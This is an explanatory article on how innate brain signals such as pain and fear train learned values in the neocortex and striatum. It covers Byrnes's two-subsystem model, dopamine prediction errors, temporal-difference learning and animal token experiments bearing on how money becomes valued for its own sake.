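# Innate brain signals and learned goals: how pain, fear and social approval anchor what the neocortex comes to value

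## What are innate signals, and what does the neocortex learn from them?

Innate signals are the outputs of brain circuits that develop mainly from genetic instructions and that mark a condition as good or bad for the animal. Examples include pain, hunger, the taste of sugar and alarm at a shadow that suddenly grows overhead. People learn most of their everyday preferences, such as disliking a particular dentist or wanting to pay off a mortgage. They learn these from how things turn out, largely with the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and innate signals determine which outcomes count as good or bad. Neuroscientists and psychologists of learning study this process. It also interests researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because anyone who builds an agent that learns from reward has to decide what to reward.

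A two-year-old puts her palm on a hot stove. It hurts, and she snatches her hand away and screams. For weeks afterwards she keeps clear of the stove, and some days she will not go into the kitchen at all. The pain is an innate signal, which a child who had never seen a stove would feel in the same way. She learned from it that stoves are bad. This is an estimate of what stoves lead to, and it stays in her brain when nothing hurts. Keeping out of the kitchen is a goal, and she can plan for it, or cry when a parent carries her in, without being in pain.

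A *reward*, in the technical sense, is a signal that marks how good or bad the current situation is, so pain counts as negative reward. A *learned value* is the brain's stored estimate of how much reward a thing, thought or plan leads to. The difference between the actual and expected reward, called the *prediction error*, changes this estimate. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that a child expects a reward of 0 from touching a hot stove and the burn gives −10. The prediction error is −10, so her estimate for stoves drops part of the way towards −10. If she had already expected −10, the same burn would have hurt just as much but barely changed her estimate.

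Pain is a *ground-truth signal* because signals like it correct learned estimates. But it is not always a reliable guide to a person's interests. A child who concludes from a painful vaccination that nurses are bad has learned correctly from the pain, even though the vaccination was good for her.

A *proxy goal* is something a person or animal pursues because it has accompanied reward, whether or not it still does. If the family moves the cooker to an outhouse and the child still avoids the kitchen, she is pursuing a proxy goal.

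The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals in *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI. Wanting to get out of debt is an explicit goal. It depends on a learned concept of debt and on innate drives that make some outcomes matter. Innate drives are much simpler. His two standard examples, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), are that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good.

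### Where the two-part model comes from

The model grew out of a comparison with machine learning. An artificial neural network typically begins with random connection strengths and improves by adjusting them to lower a *cost function*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that brains also optimise cost functions, that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows up, and that the optimising happens within an architecture that already has specialised parts. They thought evolution had given brains many cost functions, whereas many of the best-known networks of the time learned from a single one applied end to end.

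Their reason is that a young animal has to learn particular things, in roughly the right order, from little data. A general pattern-finder exposed to a baby's visual field would find plenty of patterns, but it might miss hands, which take up little of the scene and which a baby badly needs to understand. A crude built-in detector could solve the problem by picking out likely examples of hands.

Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a computer model along these lines in 2012, which Marblestone and colleagues draw on heavily. The model starts with a rule for spotting events in which one thing sets another in motion. The mover is often a hand, so the rule collects probable examples of hands. A learning system uses them to learn what hands look like and where on a body to expect them. Given a face detector and the assumption that faces tend to point towards hands, the model then learns to detect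 the direction of a person's gaze.

In Ullman's model, the learner becomes better than the crude detector that trained it, because appearance, body context and motion are separate cues and each can correct the others. The model shows that this way of learning can work, but whether infants use it was still an open question for psychologists when the 2016 paper appeared.

Marblestone and colleagues also suggested why evolution might keep cost functions separate from the learning machinery. If the whole cortex runs much the same learning procedure, an improvement to that procedure helps every area, while a change to one area's cost function adjusts only that area. Specifying what a circuit should get better at may also take far fewer biological resources than specifying the finished skill. They did not claim to know where in the tissue the separation lies. One possibility they listed is that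 some cortical circuits compute the cost functions for others, which would put part of the steering inside the cortex.

Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur turned brain theorist, gives a starker account in his popular book *A Thousand Brains*. He argues that the neocortex builds a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values", and that the trouble comes from an "old brain" underneath. Byrnes credits Hawkins's writing with pushing him towards his own view, but points out a contradiction in it. Hawkins identifies "we" with the model in the neocortex, yet he describes that "we" as trapped in a body under the old brain's control and imagining a better future, which a model with no values would not hope for.

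Byrnes's own version divides the brain into two subsystems. The *Learning Subsystem*, which he estimates is more than 90 per cent of the human brain, "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs become useful to the animal only through learning within its lifetime. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the forebrain) and the brainstem, works from birth. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, such as the code in tax software that attaches a certain form for residents of a certain state. Similarly, a cold animal gets goosebumps, and an undernourished one feels hunger and gets more reward for finding food, while its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain decrease.

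The Steering Subsystem can run some behaviour by itself, and it also sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why squirrels and humans learn different skills even though their cortexes have broadly similar learning procedures. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward high status. He admits this is oversimplified.

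Marblestone has since taken up the model in an essay for *Asterisk*. He presents it as a development of the question he raised in 2016, but calls it "far from validated in its details". The two positions are similar, but in the 2016 paper cost functions can arise almost anywhere, including from things the brain has already learned. Byrnes makes the much stronger and more contested claim that every human desire traces back, directly or indirectly, to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

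### Why "neocortex versus subcortical" is only approximate

Several large structures beneath the neocortex also learn. Popular accounts, and some technical ones, therefore use a convenient but anatomically inaccurate shorthand when they draw the division between the neocortex and "subcortical" structures.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, gives the longer list of brain parts that learn from scratch. It includes the whole cortex, even older parts such as the hippocampus, which stores memories of events. It also includes the striatum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain that includes the caudate, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens. Cortex and striatum together make up about 80 per cent of the human brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, is also on the list and adds roughly another 10 per cent. The amygdala, which dominates research on fear, belongs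 partly with the cortex and partly with the striatum, so it learns too. The hypothalamus and brainstem do not learn from scratch, and neither do a few smaller neighbours such as the habenula and parts of the pallidum. Byrnes does not count the thalamus as fully learning from scratch, but he thinks one of its main jobs is to form part of the cortex's learning machinery.

"What the neocortex values" is also shorthand, because in this theory valuing something takes both the neocortex and the striatum. As Marblestone summarises it, learned predictors estimate how rewarding a thought is and which innate reactions are about to follow. Byrnes expects these predictors to be mainly in the striatum. In the stove example, the neocortex would supply the concept of a stove, and the striatum would supply the estimate that stoves are bad.

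The Steering Subsystem also changes with experience. A circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. Another circuit, in rats, raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. In the superior colliculus, a structure on the roof of the midbrain, maps for sight, sound and eye movement stay aligned even when an experimenter fits the animal with prism glasses. Byrnes treats these as adjustable settings. Keeping track of wins may need only one changeable quantity, whereas the cortex has an enormous number of changeable connections and can store facts that no ancestor ever encountered. He concedes that there could in principle be cases between the two kinds of change, but says the examples he comes across are clearly one or the other.

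Byrnes cites evidence from newborns to support his claim that the neocortex starts out useless. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that mainly subcortical mechanisms control what newborns perceive and do, and Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs emerges only gradually over the first year and beyond. Byrnes himself warns that such data are easy to misread. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Newborns who stick out their tongues after an adult does may not be copying, since they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

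He also points out that cortical areas handling vision, speech and planning look broadly alike, which would make sense if each applied the same general learning procedure to different inputs.

Many people disagree with this assumption. Byrnes counts among his opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that the mind contains innate specialised modules, and researchers who think evolution "pretrained" the cortex. He says his confidence comes mostly from how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about brains and behaviour. That is a fair reason for him to keep using it, but it is weaker evidence for outsiders, who cannot easily tell how many other assumptions would have worked as well.

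### The pain circuit

Pain is one of the better-mapped innate signals, and its pathway has no single centre. It begins with nociceptors, nerve endings in the skin and internal organs that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. Their fibres run from the child's palm up the arm and into the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. Local circuits in the cord start pulling the hand away before the brain has time to take part, an innate reflex that does not itself teach the child anything about stoves.

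Other neurons in the dorsal horn send fibres across the cord and up to the brain. One branch reaches the thalamus, which relays signals to areas of the cortex that register where the pain is and what it feels like. Another ends in the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the upper brainstem that sends signals on to the amygdala and the hypothalamus. This route plays a large part in making pain aversive and in driving the learning that follows. A further branch goes to the periaqueductal grey, a column of tissue around the fluid channel in the midbrain. It organises freezing, flight and cries of distress, and it sends signals back down through the lower brainstem to the spinal cord, where they can weaken or strengthen the incoming pain signals.

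Through that descending control, the brain turns pain up or down according to circumstances, so pain doesn't depend only on damage. A starving animal, for instance, benefits from feeling an injury less while it looks for food, and Byrnes lists reduced sensitivity to pain among the built-in responses to undernourishment. Expectations also affect pain, which is why a placebo can relieve it. A "ground-truth" signal can therefore depend partly on the brain's learned predictions.

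The cortex records where a pain is, but it also contributes, along with the brainstem, to how unpleasant the pain feels. In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, which can follow damage to the insular cortex, people recognise a pinprick as painful but do not seem to mind it. This is compatible with the two-part model, which requires the aversive signal to start in innate circuitry but not to stay there.

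### Two ways to become afraid

Laboratory mice that have never met a bird of prey will usually bolt for shelter or freeze when a dark disc expands above them in an open arena. The retina sends signals directly to the superior colliculus, where cells respond to the looming shape and send signals on to midbrain escape circuits, including the periaqueductal grey. The basic response does not require the visual cortex, which mammals use to recognise objects.

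Brains thus have two systems for processing vision. Byrnes thinks this is unavoidable, though some writers see it as evolutionary clutter. Suppose natural selection favours mice that run from looming shapes. The genome then has to connect a detector to an escape circuit while the brain is still developing. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the individual's experience determines which of its neurons, if any, comes to represent a looming shape, so the genome cannot wire that neuron to the circuit in advance. It can wire up cells in the superior colliculus, because their role is already settled. Byrnes finds the same duplication in taste, with one processor in the medulla and another in the cortex, and in fruit flies, where odour signals go both to a learning centre called the mushroom body and to a separate region called the lateral horn.

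The argument is good if, as it assumes, the neocortex contains no innate concepts. If it did contain them, genes could attach alarm to some of them directly, and the case for a second set of senses would be weaker. The argument also makes social approval harder to explain than pain, since no innate detector obviously responds to being admired.

Conditioned fear depends on a different pathway, through the amygdala. In the standard experiment, a rat hears a tone and then gets a mild shock to the feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes it freeze. Signals about the tone reach the lateral amygdala through the thalamus and auditory cortex, and signals about the shock arrive there too. When the two coincide, the connections that carry the tone signals grow stronger, until the tone alone can activate the amygdala's output cells. Those cells act on the periaqueductal grey, which produces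 the freezing, and on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which raise the heart rate and release stress hormones.

The rat's shock corresponds to the child's burn, and the tone to the stove. The animal has learned a new trigger for reactions it already had. Learned and innate fear overlap more than this outline suggests. Anatomists have also traced routes from the superior colliculus to the amygdala, and experiments in mice suggest that some of these routes are involved in the response to looming shapes.

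Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called fear. Joseph LeDoux, the neuroscientist whose experiments on rats did much to map the conditioning circuit, came to regret calling it a fear circuit. He now distinguishes detecting and physically responding to a threat from consciously feeling afraid. The amygdala and the structures below it can manage the detection and response without awareness, while he attributes the feeling to networks in the cortex that interpret the situation. Freezing in a rat measures the response but is weak evidence about the feeling. People who have lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain have still reported panic when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide, which supports the distinction because it shows that the amygdala isn't necessary for every feeling of fear.

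Michael Fanselow, another prominent researcher on conditioning, rejects the split and argues that one circuit generates both the defensive behaviour and the feeling. We can explain how the child learns about stoves without settling this disagreement, because the explanation requires only a signal that changes the connections, whatever she feels at the time. But the disagreement matters for anyone who wants to infer from a rat's freezing that the rat is suffering.

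### What the cell types show

If the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate built-in rules, while the cortex repeats one general procedure, then the hypothalamus and brainstem should have more types of cell than the cortex. But neuroscientists long expected the cortex to have many types. Richard Masland, who had catalogued the cell types of the retina, once suggested that the cortex might have as many as 1,000.

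Two atlases of the mouse brain, published on the same day in December 2023, found the greatest variety of cell types outside the neocortex. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice and sorted them into 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neuronal. They then located the clusters in brain slices and counted how many types it took to account for 95 per cent of the mapped spots in each region. The count was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the two lower parts of the brainstem. Within the midbrain, the periaqueductal grey was especially varied.

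In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) used a separate dataset of about 4 million cells and identified 5,322 clusters. They also found fewer neuron types in the upper part of the brain than in the lower part.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who both worked on the first atlas, have since related the counts to Byrnes's division. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review article that has not been peer reviewed, they argue that learning regions grow by adding orders of magnitude more neurons while the list of types stays nearly constant, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. That could help explain how the human line doubled the size of its cortex relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years. In steering regions, by contrast, the number of types climbs steeply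 with the number of neurons, because each innate behaviour is a different problem to solve. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence and in step with breathing, or food goes into the airway.

The pattern fits the two-part model, but it would also fit other explanations. A brainstem full of specialised circuits for swallowing, breathing and posture would have a great variety of cell types even if it sent no reward signals to the cortex. A short list of cell types also does not show that the cortex learns from scratch, since genes could in principle wire a few types together in very specific patterns.

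The counts, which all come from mice, also depend on how finely types are divided. Langlieb and colleagues kept splitting clusters as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the results. Yao and colleagues report that the many types in the lower brain are closely related to one another, while the fewer types in the upper brain are highly divergent. A coarser rule might therefore shrink the gap in counts between the two regions, and "bespoke", Chen and Macosko's word for cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, may overstate how different those cells are. The thalamus is a small misfit, since Chen and Macosko list it among the diverse regions while Byrnes regards much of what it does as part of cortical learning.

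The model's supporters are not independent of one another, either. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. Marblestone cites the Langlieb atlas in support of Byrnes. The atlases are solid, and their makers set out to catalogue cells, but the interpretation comes from a small group of people who talk to each other.

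Stimulating the cells gives better evidence for innate drives than counting them, because it tests whether the cells cause the drives. The same review describes some of these experiments. In rodents, researchers have switched on particular groups of cells and produced thirst, itching, nausea or the sensation of needing air. In human patients, surgeons have set off sudden despair and shame by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus. These experiments show that small groups of cells deep in the brain can produce a specific motive, but they do not show that every motive begins there.

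### Is this the triune brain again?

The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers into which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean divided the human brain in the 1960s: a reptilian core, a "limbic system" for emotion around it, and the neocortex, for reasoning, on top. This contradicts his theory, which Carl Sagan made famous in the 1970s, that evolution added the layers one after another. The layers also group together parts that have little in common in function or embryonic development, and specialists have since abandoned the theory.

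Byrnes divides the brain into a cortex that learns and a brainstem that steers it. He admits that this resembles MacLean's triune theory, which has three layers rather than two, but he calls that theory rubbish. He keeps the division of labour and rejects MacLean's account of how it evolved. He argues that early vertebrates already had a simple learning system steered by a simple brainstem and hypothalamus, and that both have since grown more elaborate. He suspects that the arrangement is older still, because the fruit fly's mushroom body appears to share an origin with the vertebrate cortex, though he acknowledges that little is known about the common ancestor. Because he thinks both parts are ancient, he objects to the terms "old brain" and "new brain", which Hawkins kept.

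The relative size of the telencephalon did change. This front division of the brain, which contains most of the cortex and striatum, takes up 22 per cent of brain volume in frogs, 45 per cent in crocodiles, 51 per cent in chickens, 77 per cent in certain parrots, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans. Byrnes takes these figures to mean that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning system. The parrots do not fit a simple progression from reptile to mammal to human.

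The reply answers the evolutionary objection. Chen and Macosko likewise say that the dividing line is computational and has nothing to do with which part evolved first. But MacLean's critics also objected that he split the brain into a beast and a thinker, and revising the timeline doesn't address that. Byrnes responds by rejecting the moral ranking. In his model, compassion and curiosity start from innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, alongside hunger and pain. This is his biggest departure from MacLean, and it is much harder to establish than the route that pain signals from a burn take to the midbrain.

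## How does a means become an end?

A child who fears the stove has learned to care about an object that meant nothing to her before it burned her. Adults also learn to want things that once meant nothing to them, and some seem to go on wanting them after the original reason has gone. The usual example is money, which John Stuart Mill discussed in 1861 in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He thought money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because its whole worth lies in what it buys. Yet many people want money for itself, and often they want to have it more than to spend it.

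Mill argued that a means becomes an end through association. People connect money with the things it gets them until they desire the money itself. He needed an explanation because he held that people desire only happiness as an end, yet some people plainly desire virtue without thinking of happiness. His answer was that virtue also starts as a means and becomes part of happiness for those who love it. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill's admissions about money and virtue were a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the claim that people desire only pleasure.

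Psychologists later took up the same observation. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. Opponents such as Sigmund Freud and William McDougall traced every adult motive to one or a few instincts. Allport replied by comparing a motive to a tree, which grows from a seed but is no longer fed by it. He gave the example of a man who goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. Another example was a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport also cited experiments in which rats often repeated a habit when full that they had learned while hungry, and others in which rats kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after they had learned a short one.

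McDougall had a good objection to this kind of theory. If practising a means turns it into a motive, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet people rarely walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport accepted this and narrowed his claim to skills and interests that are still incomplete. For example, someone learning to drive is eager to drive, but once they have mastered it they drive to get somewhere. Scholars and artists never finish developing their skills and interests, so their interest can last for life.

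Allport collected many cases in which a motive seems to persist after its original cause is gone, but he said little about how the change happens, and his examples may not all be of the same kind. The ex-sailor clearly wants the sea, but a rat that runs a maze on a full stomach may not want anything at the end of the maze.

### How a coin gets its value from food

Temporal-difference learning is a method for passing value back from a reward to the things that come before it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, and engineers use it to train artificial systems. It needs two equations:

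error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = old V(now) + α × error

Here r is the reward at the current step, V(now) is the learned value of the current situation, and V(next) is the learned value of the one that follows. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far each error moves the estimate. In the stove example, the error depended only on the actual and expected rewards. The term γV(next) adds the learner's own estimate of what is coming to the reward that has already arrived.

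Suppose a woman who knows nothing about money picks up a coin, takes it to a shop and gets food there. The food gives a reward of 1, and the coin and the shop give no reward of their own. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.5. The learned values of the coin and the shop start at 0, and on each trip she updates the coin's value first and then the shop's.

On the first trip, the coin leads to a shop with a value of 0, so the coin's error is 0 and its value stays at 0. At the shop, the food arrives, the error is 1, and the shop's value rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the shop's value is already 0.5, so the coin's error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the coin's value rises to 0.225.

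| Trip | Coin's error | Coin's new value | Shop's error | Shop's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trips | close to 0 | close to 0.9 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

Once she has learned all this, she finds a coin on the pavement when she was expecting nothing. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, although there is no food. If she had been looking down at the pavement just before, the error raises the value of looking down by half of 0.81, to 0.405. Something that has been paired with reward can now strengthen other behaviour by itself, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*.

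The coin's own r stays at 0, and only its V has changed. She may want coins without thinking about food, but their stored value is still an estimate of food, and it should fall if shops stop accepting coins.

### Do dopamine neurons signal the error?

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that the brain computes something very like this error and that dopamine neurons broadcast it. These neurons are in the midbrain and send fibres to the striatum, frontal cortex and other areas. Researchers had already linked them to reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often in preference to food or sex, and animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food.

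In the main experiment, a light came on, and a monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

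The coin example produces the same pattern. Unexpected food gives an error of 1 and fully expected food gives 0. If the shop has a value of 1 but turns out to have no food, the error is −1. The burst at the light corresponds to the 0.81 from the coin on the pavement.

An error signal would also explain an older finding called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps giving food after the pair. The rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food always follows it. The rat already expects food when it sees the light, so there is no error to learn from.

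Schultz and colleagues acknowledged several difficulties with their account. The neurons also respond to novel objects, though usually for only a few presentations. Very few respond to cues for unpleasant events, so the recordings better support an account of how people learn to value coins than of how they learn to avoid hot stoves. The model also needs a separate marker for each moment after the light to reproduce the well-timed drop in firing, and they said that virtually nothing was known about how the brain could represent a stimulus in this way.

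Recordings show only that the firing correlates with the error. A more direct test is to produce the burst artificially and see what the animal learns. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats that were learning which events went together. If the burst carries value, a cue that comes just before it should become valuable, but it did not. The rats instead connected the cue with whatever came next, whether a reward or another cue without value. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) had already reviewed evidence that dopamine does more than transfer a quantity of value from a reward to its cue.

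If this is right, the coin may be more of a means than the worked example suggests. Dopamine would help an animal learn that coins lead to shops and shops lead to food. The animal could then work out what a coin is worth from how much it wants food at the time, without storing a fixed value for the coin.

Researchers also disagree about how timing affects learning. In most models, including the coin example, a learner who has more pairings of cue and reward in a given period learns more. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that this is false for mice. The amount the mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so the total they learned in a fixed period did not depend on how many rewards they got. The same was true of punishments. If this held for the woman with the coin, α would not be a constant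 0.5, and she would learn more from each trip to the shop when her trips were rarer. The rule may not hold for a person over months or years, but it is a reason not to assume that a reward has little effect on learning just because it is rare.

The same paper explains the result with a retrospective model, in which an animal that gets a reward looks back for what caused it. The best-known model of this kind is ANCCR, in which dopamine signals a possible causal link between events rather than an error in a forecast, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises it. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) offer another alternative, in which learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come.

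The dispute is still open. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned cue more when they arrive without warning than when a second cue precedes them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by arguing that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, which would protect the first cue as long as some cue comes before every reward. These arguments concern what dopamine computes. Psychologists knew long before the dopamine recordings that animals will work for things that merely lead to food.

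### Animals that work for tokens

In the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to put poker chips into a machine that gave them a grape for each white chip. Brass slugs also fitted the slot but produced no grape. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, reports that the animals grabbed chips and slugs equally at first but could tell them apart within days. Three females who shared a cage scrambled for the chips, stole them from one another and left the slugs on the floor. The chimpanzees lifted a weighted handle to earn chips about as readily as they did for grapes, but did no work for slugs. Two of them, Moos and Bimba, would work for chips they could not spend until the next day.

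The magazine's writer calls these two "money-mad", and Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. But he worked much less when he already had chips. When he started with none, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in a ten-minute test. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it 13 times. He could not have been tired, because he had not done any work yet. An animal that valued chips for themselves would have had no obvious reason to stop so soon.

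Wolfe also tested whether the chips' value depended on what the animals needed. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) summarises the test. Three chimpanzees could choose between yellow chips that bought water and black chips that bought peanuts. Before each session they went 16 hours without food or 16 hours without water, alternating every two days. They generally chose the chip for whatever they lacked.

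Money differs from these chips because it buys almost anything, so even an owner who has just eaten nearly always lacks something it could buy. B. F. Skinner had suggested that such all-purpose rewards should be stronger and last longer. DeFulio and colleagues tested this with pigeons, using coloured lights as tokens. One colour could be exchanged for food, another for water, and white for either. The pigeons, which were short of water, earned more of the all-purpose tokens than of the others. Money's wide range of uses may partly explain why the love of it seems detached from any particular need.

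Some writers thought that Wolfe's chimpanzees understood the chips as symbols. Skinner, in *Cumulative Record*, replied that he had conditioned a rat to behave in a similar way. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, take a middle position. They regard spending a token at once as more likely to be a conditioned response, and saving it as better evidence that the animal expects to exchange it later. They describe an experiment with ten capuchin monkeys that had learned to exchange one type of token for three pieces of food and another type for one. The monkeys then chose between a single three-piece token and up to five one-piece tokens. Only four monkeys took whichever option would get them more food. Two preferred the larger number of tokens even when it got them less food. The other four preferred the three-piece token even to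 four or five one-piece tokens, and behaved as though each type of token had its own stored value, which they could not add up.

Other animals trade when there is nothing to gain. A capuchin called Trader, also described in the *Natural History* article, sometimes offered his experimenter worthless yellow chips, usually after he had eaten a lot of his favourite food. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that birds without tokens sometimes pushed other objects through the wire mesh, although nobody had ever given them food for doing so. Researchers who saw similar behaviour in ravens and capuchins attributed it to a liking for exchange itself. The crow researchers prefer a simpler explanation, that their birds had connected handing something over with food and probably attached no particular value to the token.

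*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that looks much more like a miser than Moos does. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially, gave the raccoon food for picking up a coin and dropping it into a metal box, but it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. When they required two coins for each reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together, and the rubbing got worse over time even though it earned no food.

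The Brelands had a similar problem with pigs. They trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but over weeks or months the pigs began, one after another, to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the behaviour.

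The Brelands concluded that the animals had drifted from what they had learned towards the way their species handles food, not that they had come to love coins. They called this "instinctive drift". Raccoons rub and wash their food, which can take the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. Temporal-difference learning does not predict this drift. A raccoon that drops the coin gets food sooner than one that holds on to it, so dropping the coin should have the higher value. Most likely, learning had given the coins a value as a way to get food and had also made them a trigger for innate behaviour that evolved for food.

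### Four things that "for its own sake" can mean

When someone eagerly picks up a coin, at least four different things could be happening in her brain, and people describe all of them by saying that she values it for its own sake.

She may want bread, know that the coin will buy it, and have the bread in mind as she bends down. In that case the description is wrong, though an onlooker could easily make the mistake.

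She may want this coin without having a purchase in mind. Coins have led to good things before, so her brain stores an estimate of their value (V in the equation) of about 0.9, which is enough to make her want another.

She may be acting from habit, which can look like devotion but does not require her to want anything. The sight of a coin sets off the movement because she has made it so often before, however much or little she values a coin at the moment. Allport's well-fed rats may also have been acting from habit.

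Finally, coins may have become rewarding. Some circuit that produces reward now responds when she gets one, so r in the equation is no longer 0. An innate reaction can acquire a learned trigger, as when a rat comes to freeze at a tone that has predicted a shock, so this does not require a gene for liking coins. The coin is an end in the full sense only in this case, because its value no longer depends entirely on what it leads to.

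More than one of these can be true of the same person, and they look alike until someone changes what the coin leads to or how much she wants that outcome. Mill's explanation by association accounts well for a stored value. A miser who has only a stored value for money is still acting on a forecast of other rewards, even if he never thinks about them. Mill's claim that money has become part of the miser's happiness is stronger. It implies that having money is now rewarding in itself, which an association between money and its uses does not establish. Even showing that would not answer Moore, because reward in the technical sense is a training signal and need not be a pleasure.

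Allport's position also requires more than a stored value. He claimed that the tie to the original drive had broken, but the woman's estimate of 0.9 is still tied to food.

### Byrnes's rule

In 2025 Byrnes proposed a rule that would exclude some of these possibilities. He argues that a person wants to do something only if she sees it as a means to something else she consciously has in mind at that moment, as when someone goes upstairs to get a sweater, or if doing it has an ongoing history of being followed within a second or so by what he calls primary reward. He bases the rule on how he thinks the brain assigns credit for rewards, not on an experimental test.

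He applies the rule to social life. People who enjoy admiration are not usually thinking about the long-term benefits of status, so if the rule is right, being admired must produce an immediate reward.

For Byrnes, primary reward includes both direct signals, such as a burn or a sweet taste, and innate reactions that a learned prediction sets off, such as disgust or bodily arousal. He explained this in reply to a reader who had pointed out that the rule would seem to be wrong if the term covered only direct signals. Reactions of the second kind depend on what he calls a *short-term predictor*, a learned circuit that forecasts an innate reaction and can also trigger it. For example, a man who was once violently sick after eating oysters may feel real disgust at the thought of them.

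Byrnes does not count the stored value itself as primary reward. In his model, the striatum estimates how good a thought is, and the Steering Subsystem either accepts that estimate or overrides it using other information, such as pain, taste or a learned prediction of salt when the body is short of it. When the Steering Subsystem accepts the estimate, it sends the same number back as the correct answer. The brain then learns nothing new about whether the coin was worth having, because the estimate has been compared only with itself.

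Taken literally, the rule is stricter than temporal-difference learning. In the coin example, temporal-difference learning can keep coins attractive even though the food comes much later and the woman is not thinking about it, as long as the shop keeps selling her food. Under Byrnes's rule, that is not enough. If the rule applies to chimpanzees, then Moos, who worked for chips he could not spend until the next day, either had grapes in mind or got something from the chips straight away, perhaps the excitement of expecting food.

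Byrnes and Allport disagree less than they appear to. Byrnes can accept that the original reward has stopped, because his rule requires only that some reward continues. The ex-sailor no longer needs wages from the sea, but he may still get pleasure from wind and open water, or from daydreaming about them. One of Allport's examples arguably fits Byrnes's rule better. A mother does not want her child and at first looks after him for fear of what the neighbours will say, but years later she loves him even though he has turned out badly. Allport thought the practice of devotion had created a new motive. But caring for a baby involves much touching, smiling and comforting, and if any of that is innately rewarding, it could have taken over from the fear.

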